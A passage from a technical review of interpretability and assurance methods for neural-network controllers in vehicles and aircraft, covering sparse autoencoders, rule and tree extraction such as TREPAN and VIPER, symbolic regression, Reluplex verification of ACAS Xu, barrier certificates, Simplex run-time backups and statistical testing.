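The planner became more cautious, which improved safety but reduced progress. The original model, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall, so the net improvement was 0.069 rather than 0.096. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the score even though it reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activations, which suggests that the missing 0.5% affected the driving.

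It is less clear that understanding the network produced the gain. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their effects on the scores and do not name a concept for any of them. A larger autoencoder with 1,024 entries raised the overall score to 0.552 with nothing switched off, so replacing the activations with an approximate copy can improve the result on its own. Switching off three randomly chosen features would have shown how much the choice mattered, but Motzkus and Bernhard do not report this comparison.

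### Turning a green light red

Engineers can also alter the camera image and the internal features separately, and check whether the effects agree. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this with a planner that uses one front camera. They trained the planner on 250,000 samples of Waymo driving data and fitted sparse autoencoders to its activations.

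The features contained the route command, which is unsurprising because the planner receives it as an input. Groups of features that tended to be active together identified whether the command was to go straight, left or right with 98.3% accuracy. The command and the car's recent motion accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14.3% by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

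Gagvani and colleagues isolated the effect of the image by using image-editing software to turn green traffic lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, while leaving the other inputs unchanged. In one scene, turning the light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping.

The team then restored the features' normal values, increased one feature at a time and measured the effect on braking. If a feature that becomes more active at a red light also helps to stop the car, increasing it should make the planner brake harder. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance if both directions were equally likely. The correlation between a feature's response to a reason for stopping and its effect on braking was only 0.172. Many features that responded to a reason for stopping therefore had little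 effect on braking, or the opposite effect.

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to help the planner choose among its 50 candidate paths. A small added network corrected the planner's estimate of each path's error, which brought the selected path 3.44% closer to the recorded one on average. The same correction based on ordinary activations achieved 80% of that improvement, so separating the features contributed only a small part of the gain. All these tests were open-loop, so they don't show that the corrected planner would drive better on the road.

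## Describing or replacing the network with rules, trees and formulas

A symbolic surrogate is a rule set, decision tree, program or formula meant to reproduce the behaviour of a whole network, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders pick out individual parts of its computation. Engineers produce a surrogate by distillation, searching for a readable model whose outputs match the network's.

Rules, trees and formulas are appealing because they resemble the software that engineers already know how to check. An assessor can read a short decision tree line by line, existing proof tools can handle its comparisons and sums, and a cheap processor can run it. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning. About 29% of them extract a symbolic description from a trained network, and rule sets and decision trees are still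 the most common kind of explanation across the field.

### Extracting trees in the 1990s

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm divides its training data at every branch, so it has few examples left when it chooses the lower branches. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that avoids this problem by generating new inputs that satisfy the conditions higher in the tree and running the network on each one to label it. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing any split.

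TREPAN extends the tree wherever it can gain the most fidelity. It gives each unfinished branch the priority

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity covers only those inputs. A branch with a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.9 has a priority of 0.04. Another with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.5 has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN extends that one first.

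A split can also combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three: gap below 18 m, brake lights ahead, speed above 10 m/s". This keeps the tree short but makes each split harder to read.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes and tested them on four classification tasks, including the diagnosis of heart disease. The trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples and were more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right in 84.5% of cases, TREPAN's tree in 81.8% and the standard tree in 71.0%.

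Engineers soon considered extracted rules for safety-critical systems. In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) observed that neural networks did not fit established methods for developing and certifying software, and that testing on data similar to the training data was one of the few checks available. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) extracted rules from a type of network used in flight control to find out whether the rules could help verify it alongside other techniques. Because that network adapted during flight, rules extracted on the ground might no longer describe it after take-off.

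### Why copying the network's choices is not enough

TREPAN's networks classified separate cases, but a controller works in closed loop. If a tree learns from recordings of the network's driving but then brakes slightly late, it will reach states that the recordings don't contain, such as travelling at 12 m/s with only 10 m left. DAgger, described in the first section, solves this problem, with the network as the expert.

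Even with the right states, some disagreements are more serious than others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an artificial example with a time limit of 30 steps. The best policy moves left along a row of positions and turns off just before the end to collect 30 points. A policy that always moves left differs from it at only one step but misses the turn and scores nothing, while one that always moves right agrees with it at only one step but collects more than 29 points at the other end. Selecting the policy with the highest fidelity would therefore favour always moving left, despite its lower score.

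### VIPER, step by step

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, deals with both problems. It starts from a network trained with reinforcement learning and repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, when there is no tree yet, run the network.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
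3. Give each state a weight that reflects the cost of a wrong action.
4. Draw a training sample in which states with higher weights appear more often, and fit a new tree to it with a standard algorithm.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performed best. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total reward expected from s if the network stays in control. Q(s, a) is the total if the controller takes action a first and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst possible action in s.

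Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s is 100 m from an obstacle and V is 50. Braking for one step wastes a little time, lowering the total to 49, so the weight is 1. At 18 m, failing to brake leads to a collision and a total of −50, so the weight is 100. VIPER is therefore 100 times as likely to draw the second state for training, and the tree's limited number of branches go towards getting such decisions right.

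In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger with equal weights needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for several other tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five test states can change before the action changes |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The controller never loses, after a repair |
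| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Making a simulated two-legged robot run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The simplified Pong result shows how such a proof works. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to return a bouncing ball. Because the tree compares numbers with thresholds and the ball moves in straight lines, the whole game can be written as linear equations and inequalities. Bastani and colleagues used a logic solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such constraints, to look for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and does not return there within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, the ball always returns to the upper half, so the controller never loses.

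The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The team located the part of the tree responsible and added a node at the top that selects a safer action in that situation. The solver then found no further counterexamples, and each check took less than five seconds. The original network had not made this mistake, but nobody could repair it by adding one line.

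The other proofs are limited in scope. The pole result covers ten steps from a small range of starting positions and uses a simplified model of the cart's motion. The team also tried to prove that a controller would bring the pole to rest upright, but neither the tree nor the network had this property. Training had rewarded the network only for keeping the pole above a certain height. The team had to extract a new tree from a conventional controller designed to be stable.

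VIPER also needs meaningful inputs. The Pong network worked from screen images, but the tree received quantities such as the ball's position and velocity, which other software had to supply. VIPER would therefore suit the racing drone's motor network, which takes an estimate of position and motion, better than NVIDIA's steering network, which takes a camera image.

A tree that a solver can check may still be too large for a person to understand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* reports that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but not the best possible for their size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through the computations of a deep VIPER tree themselves. If the 769-node Pong tree were evenly balanced, each decision would take only about nine comparisons, but a reader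 would have to consider all 385 leaves to know everything the controller might do.

### Searching for a driving program

A basic decision tree selects from a fixed list of actions and has no memory. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) instead searches for short programs, which can calculate an exact amount of steering or acceleration and use past sensor readings. The paper tests the method on a simulated racing car.

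The number of possible programs is enormous, so people first write a template, called a sketch, that restricts the search. Here the sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula with three terms: the current difference from a target, the sum of recent differences, and how fast the measured value is changing. The search had to find the constants and the switching conditions.

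The algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search, starts by training a network to drive. It then generates programs that fit the sketch, adjusts their constants to imitate the network, and keeps the one that earns the most reward. That program drives a lap, and the network labels the situations the program encounters. The algorithm searches for a similar program that agrees better with the network on the enlarged set of situations, and repeats the process until the reward stops improving.

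One of the resulting programs calculates acceleration as

3.97(r − e) + 0.01 Σ(r − eₖ) + 48.79(e′ − e),

where e is the latest engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, e′ is the reading before it, and the sum covers the last five readings. The target r is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. With a steady engine speed of 0.40, the program outputs about 0.16 on the centre line and 0 elsewhere.

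A reader can see that this program uses only two of the 29 available sensors, neither of which detects a bend ahead. That may partly explain why the car was slow. Using two programs, one for steering and one for acceleration, it completed a lap of the easier track in 61.56 seconds, compared with 54.27 for the network. On the harder track it took 2 minutes 38.87 seconds, compared with 1 minute 49.66.

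Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the sketch, or without labels for the situations that the programs reached, a 12-hour search found no program that could complete a lap of either track. Without the network's guidance, the search found a slow program for the easier track and none for the harder one.

They also proved two properties of the acceleration program. If the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the acceleration command can't change by more than 0.49 from one step to the next. The second property is that the command stays between −54.53 and 53.03, which is of little use because the simulator clips commands to a much narrower range. Neither proof shows that the car stays on the track.

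The programs also completed four tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all of them. Verma and colleagues saw this as an advantage of programs, but Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, 2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They retrained networks with a smaller reward for speed. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier track, 76% completed one unfamiliar track and 69% completed the other. Only 4 of 15 networks learned the harder track, but all four completed both of its unfamiliar test tracks. A readable program can therefore be easier to check without being inherently better on new tracks.

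A program may also be unable to express what the network does. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a successor, PROPEL, that addresses this during training. Rajabpour and colleagues explain that PROPEL keeps the network's behaviour close to what a program can reproduce.

### Finding a formula by symbolic regression

Ordinary regression fits the constants in a formula that people have chosen. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well, and balances its error against its length. One way to do this is to minimise

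error + λ × length,

where λ is a number that sets how much accuracy the engineers will give up for simplicity.

Suppose a network brakes at exactly the right distance, and engineers record that distance at 6, 12, 18 and 24 m/s. The correct values are 6, 18, 36 and 60 m. The table compares three candidate formulas, with length measured by counting every number, variable and operation:

| Formula for the braking distance | Length | Average error | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 1 |
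|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2v | 3 | 6 m | 7.5 | 9 |
| v²/10 | 5 | 3 m | 5.5 | 8 |
| 0.5v + v²/12 | 9 | 0 m | 4.5 | 9 |

The search selects the correct formula when λ is 0.5, but when λ is 1 it selects the shorter v²/10, which gives 14.4 m instead of 18 m at 12 m/s. A car that used this formula would brake too late, and a reader could not see the error by looking at the formula alone.

The formula with the smallest error is not always the most useful. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits formulas to a network that predicts how a system moves, so that a solver can search for dangerous behaviour. A formula with a complexity score of 30 best matched the network's predictions at individual moments, but a shorter formula with a score of 23 was more accurate over the whole simulated motion. The researchers therefore selected formulas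 by simulating complete trajectories. The network in this study models the system to be controlled, not the controller, but small errors can accumulate in either case.

Engineers can make the search easier by starting with a formula they trust. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) does this for a network that trades to reduce financial risk, keeping a standard textbook formula and searching only for a correction to it. In a car, engineers could keep 0.5v + v²/12 and search for whatever the network adds to it. Measured against the textbook formula, the resulting trading formulas often did as well as the network and sometimes better, but they did not consistently outperform the network.

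Controllers with many outputs pose a further problem, because the number of possible joint formulas grows very rapidly with the number of outputs. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies a controller for mobile phone networks, distils each output separately, then uses another module to enforce limits that involve several outputs. A car would need something similar, because steering and braking formulas that are each reasonable could together require more grip than the tyres have.

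Engineers can also test the distillation method itself. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which distils the controllers of simulated creatures, proposes generating example decisions from a known symbolic policy, recovering a policy from those examples, and measuring how often the two choose the same action. A real network has no original rule to compare with. A good result also applies mainly to the kind of inputs tested, and random inputs may differ from the situations a vehicle meets.

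### Ford's highway planner in 81 conditions

The most detailed example for road vehicles comes from Lancaster University and Ford. *Explaining Deep Learning Models Through Rule-Based Approximation and Visualization* (Soares, Angelov and colleagues, 2021) approximates a network that Ford had trained with reinforcement learning to drive on a simulated motorway. The network receives 20 numbers describing the car's lateral position and the positions and speeds of vehicles around it. It selects one of eight actions: keep going, accelerate, brake, brake hard, or change lane to either side, with or without braking.

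Soares and colleagues ran the network in simulation and recorded 256,960 states and the action the network chose in each. They applied a version of xDNN, the prototype method described earlier, treating each action as a class. The prototypes are traffic situations instead of photographs, so every number in them has a meaning, unlike the 4,096 image features xDNN uses for photographs.

As in xDNN, unusually typical or untypical examples become prototypes. This version also creates one when a state is too far from the nearest existing prototype. The result is one rule per action:

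IF the state resembles prototype 1 OR prototype 2 OR …, THEN brake.

The rules are fuzzy, which means that a condition can be partly true, and the action with the strongest match wins.

This produced 4,443 prototypes, including 1,315 for "keep going" alone, which is far too many to read. Soares and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring prototypes for the same action into MegaClouds, leaving 81 conditions across the eight rules. Their formula for how well a state x matches a MegaCloud with P prototypes is

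((1/P) Σⱼ sⱼ⁶)^(1/6),

where sⱼ is the resemblance to prototype j. The sixth power gives most of the influence to the closest prototype. If a state's resemblance to two prototypes is 0.8 and 0.2, the match is about 0.71, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

The final rules represent each MegaCloud by the average of its merged prototypes. This shortens the rules, but an average of several traffic situations may not match any situation the network was given.

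The team also reduced the number of inputs. For each action, they ranked the inputs by how closely their values cluster around the average, then removed the lowest-ranked ones until agreement with the network began to fall. Agreement rose from 94.54% with all 20 inputs to 98.94% with seven. For "keep going", the seven included the gaps to the three vehicles in front and the relative speed of the one directly ahead. However, the ranking doesn't measure how the network responds when an input changes, so an input could rank highly even if the network ignored it.

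### How well the rules match the planner

The table shows the share of the network's decisions that each model reproduced:

| Model | Conditions | All actions | Keep going | Brake | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prototypes | 4,443 | 98.94% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| MegaClouds | 81 | 97.88% | 99.34% | 82.9% | 81.45% |
| Ordinary decision tree | not given | 97.02% | 98.82% | 83.4% | 82.26% |
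| Random forest (many trees combined) | not given | 98.31% | 99.4% | 88.6% | 98.1% |

Merging the prototypes lowered overall fidelity by only about one percentage point, but the loss was mainly in the decisions that matter most for safety. The 81 conditions missed nearly one in five of the network's hard-braking decisions. These misses have little effect on overall fidelity because the network chose "keep going" in about 85% of the states. A rule that always chose "keep going" would have had about 85% fidelity without ever braking.

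VIPER's weights address this imbalance, while Soares and colleagues counted every state equally. They also chose seven inputs because that number gave the highest agreement in their tests, so the 98.94% figure may be slightly optimistic. They did not report using the rules to drive, even in simulation.

Soares and colleagues also draw the rules as pictures. One kind shows the range of each input as a trapezoid. For example, a gap between 10 and 20 m might satisfy a condition completely, with the match falling steadily to zero at 5 m and 25 m. A gap of 22.5 m would then half satisfy it. Another kind shows the road from above, with solid cars marking the limits of a MegaCloud and faint cars marking the zone where the rule gradually stops applying. An engineer can recognise a traffic situation more quickly in such a drawing than in a list of seven numbers. The researchers did not test whether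 seeing the drawings helped people predict what the network would do.

### Fitting a braking rule

The braking example shows how a fidelity figure depends on the states used to calculate it. Suppose a network brakes whenever the gap d is at most 0.5v + v²/12, where v is the speed. Engineers who don't know this formula fit a rule with one speed threshold and one gap threshold to ten recorded states, and get "if v > 10 and d < 15, brake".

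| Speed v (m/s) | Gap d (m) | Network | Rule | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | keep speed | keep speed | yes |
| 8 | 12 | keep speed | keep speed | yes |
| 8 | 30 | keep speed | keep speed | yes |
| 11 | 12 | brake | brake | yes |
| 11 | 14 | brake | brake | yes |
| 11 | 16 | keep speed | keep speed | yes |
| 12 | 14 | brake | brake | yes |
| 12 | 17 | brake | keep speed | no |
| 12 | 25 | keep speed | keep speed | yes |
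| 12 | 40 | keep speed | keep speed | yes |

The rule agrees with the network in nine of the ten states, so its fidelity on this set is 90%. No rule of the same form can do better. Raising the gap threshold to 18 m would correct the error at 12 m/s, but the rule would then brake at 11 m/s with a gap of 16 m, where the network does not. The gap at which the network brakes increases with speed, and a single threshold can't reproduce that.

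VIPER might give each of the four braking states a weight of 100 and each of the others a weight of 1. The rule's weighted agreement would then be 306 out of 406, or 75%. The set also contains no speeds above 12 m/s. Adding three states at 24 m/s, with gaps of 58, 55 and 50 m, would reduce the unweighted fidelity to 9 out of 13, or 69%, because the network brakes in all three and the rule in none.

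These percentages don't measure what would happen if the rule controlled the car. At 12 m/s, it would start braking too late to avoid a collision, which a later section describes.

### Replacement, explanation or run-time check

Engineers can use a surrogate in three ways, and each requires different evidence.

A surrogate that replaces the network should be judged by its own behaviour. Bastani and colleagues could repair their Pong tree without checking whether the change made it less like the network, because the proof applied to the tree that would play the game. Imitation is then only a way to find a good controller. The drawback is any performance lost in the process, such as the racing programs' slower laps.

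Replacing a network doesn't always save computing resources, though. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) starts with controllers that other software had constructed to be provably correct. Each controller was a table listing the allowed actions for every state, and these tables could be too large for an embedded processor's memory. The researchers trained a network to reproduce each table and stored a short list of exceptions for the states where the network was wrong, which reduced the memory required by a factor of about 7,000 on average. They checked the network against every entry in the table, so the combination kept the original guarantee.

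If the network stays in control and the surrogate serves as an explanation, fidelity is essential. The fitted rule, for example, would mislead an investigator about any car travelling at 24 m/s. But high fidelity doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, as with the network that reacted to hazard lights. Stan and colleagues also warn of surrogate drift, in which the description no longer matches the model. This could happen if a team retrained the network and kept using the old rules.

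A surrogate can also run alongside the network as a check, with the vehicle slowing down or alerting the driver when the two disagree. Even a high-fidelity surrogate could then trigger frequent alarms. Ford's planner and its 81 conditions disagreed on 2.12% of states. If a car made ten decisions a second and disagreements were equally common on the road, one would occur about every five seconds, and most would probably be harmless.

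Raising the fidelity would reduce the alarms but also make the check less useful. A perfect copy of the hazard-light network would fail to brake for an unlit lorry too, so their outputs would never differ. The rule "brake when d falls to 0.5v + v²/12" would catch the mistake because it responds to the gap. Engineers therefore have good reason to derive the rule for a run-time check from the safety requirement rather than from the network's behaviour.

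## Assuring behaviour without explaining it

A run-time check based on the stopping distance works even if nobody knows what the network responds to. This suggests the more radical position that safety doesn't require explanations at all. Whether a car hits something depends on what the car does, regardless of how the network computes its output. Engineers can therefore try to prove that dangerous actions never occur, block them as they arise, or measure how rare they are.

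On this view, explanations can be a distraction. A rule can be readable and still wrong, like the formula v²/10 in the previous section. A convincing but unfaithful explanation can lead an assessor to approve a dangerous controller. A proof about the network itself avoids both problems, because it holds whether or not anyone understands the network.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) comes close to this position. It states that manual reasoning about large networks "is impossible" because people cannot comprehend their structure, and concludes that engineers need automatic verification. The European Space Agency's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) takes a similar approach to spacecraft. It mentions explainable AI as a response to black-box networks, but the project itself calculates strict limits on where a network-controlled spacecraft can go. *A New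 Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) also calls for engineers to specify and analyse how AI systems behave, as they do for conventional control systems. However, it doesn't dismiss explanation altogether, since it counts poor explainability among the weaknesses of current AI.

### Proving a property of a network

Network verification applies formal verification to the network itself. Katz and colleagues' method works on networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

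Suppose a small network decides whether to brake at 12 m/s, using only the gap d. It has two ReLUs,

h₁ = max(0, 20 − d) and h₂ = max(0, 10 − d),

and it brakes whenever h₁ − 3h₂ is above zero. The engineers want to prove that it brakes at every gap from 0 to 18 m. A solver searches that range for a gap at which the output is zero or less:

1. The sum inside h₁ is positive throughout the range, so the solver replaces h₁ with 20 − d.
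2. If d is at least 10, h₂ is 0 and the output is 20 − d. This is never below 2, so there is no violation here.
3. If d is below 10, h₂ is 10 − d and the output is 2d − 10. This is zero or less whenever d is 5 or less, so the solver returns a counterexample, such as d = 4.

The network fails to brake when the obstacle is very close. Tests at 6, 10, 14 and 18 m would all have missed the fault. If the solver had found no violation in either case, the engineers would have had a proof for every gap in the range.

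Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of these. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, by allowing a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent while it searches. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

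### The ACAS Xu networks

Their test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 MB.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice determine which network the system uses. The network scores "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns in each direction, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

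Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for all 42 networks checked |
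| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the 1 network checked |

The first row alone took about four and a half days of computing. The violation in the last row confirmed a discrepancy with the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The team planned to correct it by retraining.

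### What current tools can prove

Verification tools have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, the much larger image-recognition network that xDNN uses, which has 138 million parameters.

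However, the VGG-16 properties cover only small changes to particular photographs. Network size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition included three traffic-sign networks with about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and 45 properties requiring that their classifications stay the same under small changes to the pixels. No tool proved any of the 45. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, so no tool could have proved those properties.

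The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Error counts ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for an unfinished new entry. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee correct results. The competition's organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that other software could check.

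### From single decisions to whole journeys

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice, so an aircraft could receive advice that satisfies all of them and still collide after a series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop by dividing the possible states into a grid and working backwards from collisions. They found cases in which the original system, without the grid, also collided.

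A barrier certificate is one way to prove safety in closed loop. It is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or less in every starting state.
- B is above zero in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, it is falling.

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to cross the boundary where B is zero, but B always decreases there. The system therefore stays safe indefinitely, and this can be shown without simulating its trajectories.

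For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a possible certificate is B = v²/8 − d, ignoring reaction time. At 12 m/s, B reaches zero when the gap is 18 m. If the controller then brakes at 6 m/s², v²/8 falls at 1.5v while the gap shrinks at v, so B falls at 0.5v. A proof would have to show that the network brakes this hard at every point on the boundary where the car is moving.

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020), one network learns to control the system while a second learns the certificate. Training penalises both for violating the three conditions at sampled states, and a solver then checks the conditions over all states. In one example, a controller with five hidden neurons keeps a simulated car near a straight path. The certificate network has ten hidden neurons.

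These proofs need equations for the vehicle's motion. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the certificate above fails, because v²/8 then falls no faster than the gap shrinks.

### Handing control to a verified backup

With run-time assurance, engineers don't need to prove anything about the network. In the Simplex architecture, the network controls the vehicle until a monitor predicts trouble, and a simpler backup controller then takes over. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup.

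*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on a simulated rover that drives to a target among stationary obstacles. The backup first brakes as hard as possible, at 1.6 m/s², which stops the rover in 0.2 m from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. A safety distance of 0.2 m and a further 0.01 m for blind spots between sensors bring the total to 0.41 m. A state is called recoverable if every obstacle is at least that far away, because the backup can then keep the rover safe.

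Every tenth of a second, the monitor simulates the network's proposed action for one step. If the rover is 0.45 m from an obstacle at top speed and the proposed action is to continue, the simulated gap shrinks to 0.37 m. The monitor then rejects the action and the backup brakes.

In the original Simplex design, the backup then stayed in control permanently. Phan and colleagues' version returns control to the network once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The difference between the two distances prevents control from switching back and forth at every step.

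Their version also retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, which are simulated but not carried out, and it receives a large penalty for any that would lead to an unrecoverable state. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and increased the number in which it reached the target from 865 to 970.

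They also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. A controller can't remove insulin after giving too much, so the backup turns off the pump. The monitor has to act before blood sugar falls too low. The team deliberately undertrained the network. On its own, it proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, but after retraining it never did.

Penalising the network's mistakes was important. In a test with a simulated pendulum, the team replaced some networks' dangerous actions with safe ones during training, and the networks learned from the replacements. These networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties proposed none.

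The safety guarantee assumes that the monitor has full information about the vehicle's state and can predict its motion. A monitor that relied on the same faulty camera network as the controller would miss the same unlit lorry. The guarantee also requires a safe backup action, but an emergency stop on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. Ullrich and colleagues note that fallbacks based on safety thresholds work with many kinds of AI but limit what the AI can do.

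### Three million hours without a failure

Statistical testing requires neither equations nor access to the network. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of passing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. Engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

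The team needs about 3 million failure-free hours to support a claim of less than one failure in a million hours. One vehicle driving day and night would take 342 years, while a fleet of 1,000 would take 125 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. If the team then retrains the network to correct the fault, the count should strictly start again, because a different controller drove the earlier hours. Phan and colleagues' continual retraining makes the network's failure rate hard to measure for the same reason, but the Simplex guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on the network.

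The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match the vehicle's operating conditions. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification methods tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had passed every one, the result would support only the claim that it fails in fewer than two per million encounters of the kind simulated. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient because faults could remain between the tested points. ESA raises the same objection to random simulation of spacecraft controllers.

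### What must a camera network do?

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write down because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a network that takes camera images, an equivalent property might be "if a pedestrian is within 18 m, brake". A solver would need that condition as a set of pixel values, and nobody can define all the images that show a pedestrian. This is why so many image properties in the competition concern small changes to a chosen picture.

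One workaround is to put an image generator in front of the network. In a competition problem described by Ladner and colleagues, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The solver can then check that the estimate stays close to the original distance, and the two best tools settled 20 of 21 such problems. However, a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces an unlit lorry at night, the proof does not cover that case.

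In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the neural network that processes camera images out of the proof. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to stay on a taxiway. They model the controller and the aircraft's motion, then calculate which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. During operation, a monitor checks the network's estimates against these sequences. Since the aircraft doesn't know its true position, the monitor may have to reject some sequences that would have been harmless.

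Engineers can define failure for monitors and statistical tests by what the vehicle does, such as leaving the taxiway or hitting something. They still have to choose the right variables and conditions. A fleet that never drove at night would provide no evidence about how its vehicles respond to unlit lorries in the dark, however many hours it drove.

None of the three methods identifies the cause of a failure. A solver returns an input, a monitor records that it intervened, and a test records a crash. Sometimes engineers can correct the fault anyway, as with the retrained rover, but people may need to understand a violation before deciding whether it matters. When 35 ACAS Xu networks gave "clear of conflict" the worst score, Katz and colleagues attributed this to the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The behaviour was then judged acceptable, which the solver's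 counterexamples could not have established.

Defenders of assurance without explanation can reply that explanations don't supply the missing specification either. A saliency map of the hazard-light network would not define which images contain an obstacle. A concept bottleneck with a value called "pedestrian ahead" leaves the people who label the training images to decide which ones show a pedestrian ahead.

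This is a good argument against replacing proofs and tests with explanations, but explanations can still help the people who design the tests. The saliency map gives them a reason to test with an unlit lorry, which a fleet might drive for years without meeting.

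## Does an interpretable controller perform worse?

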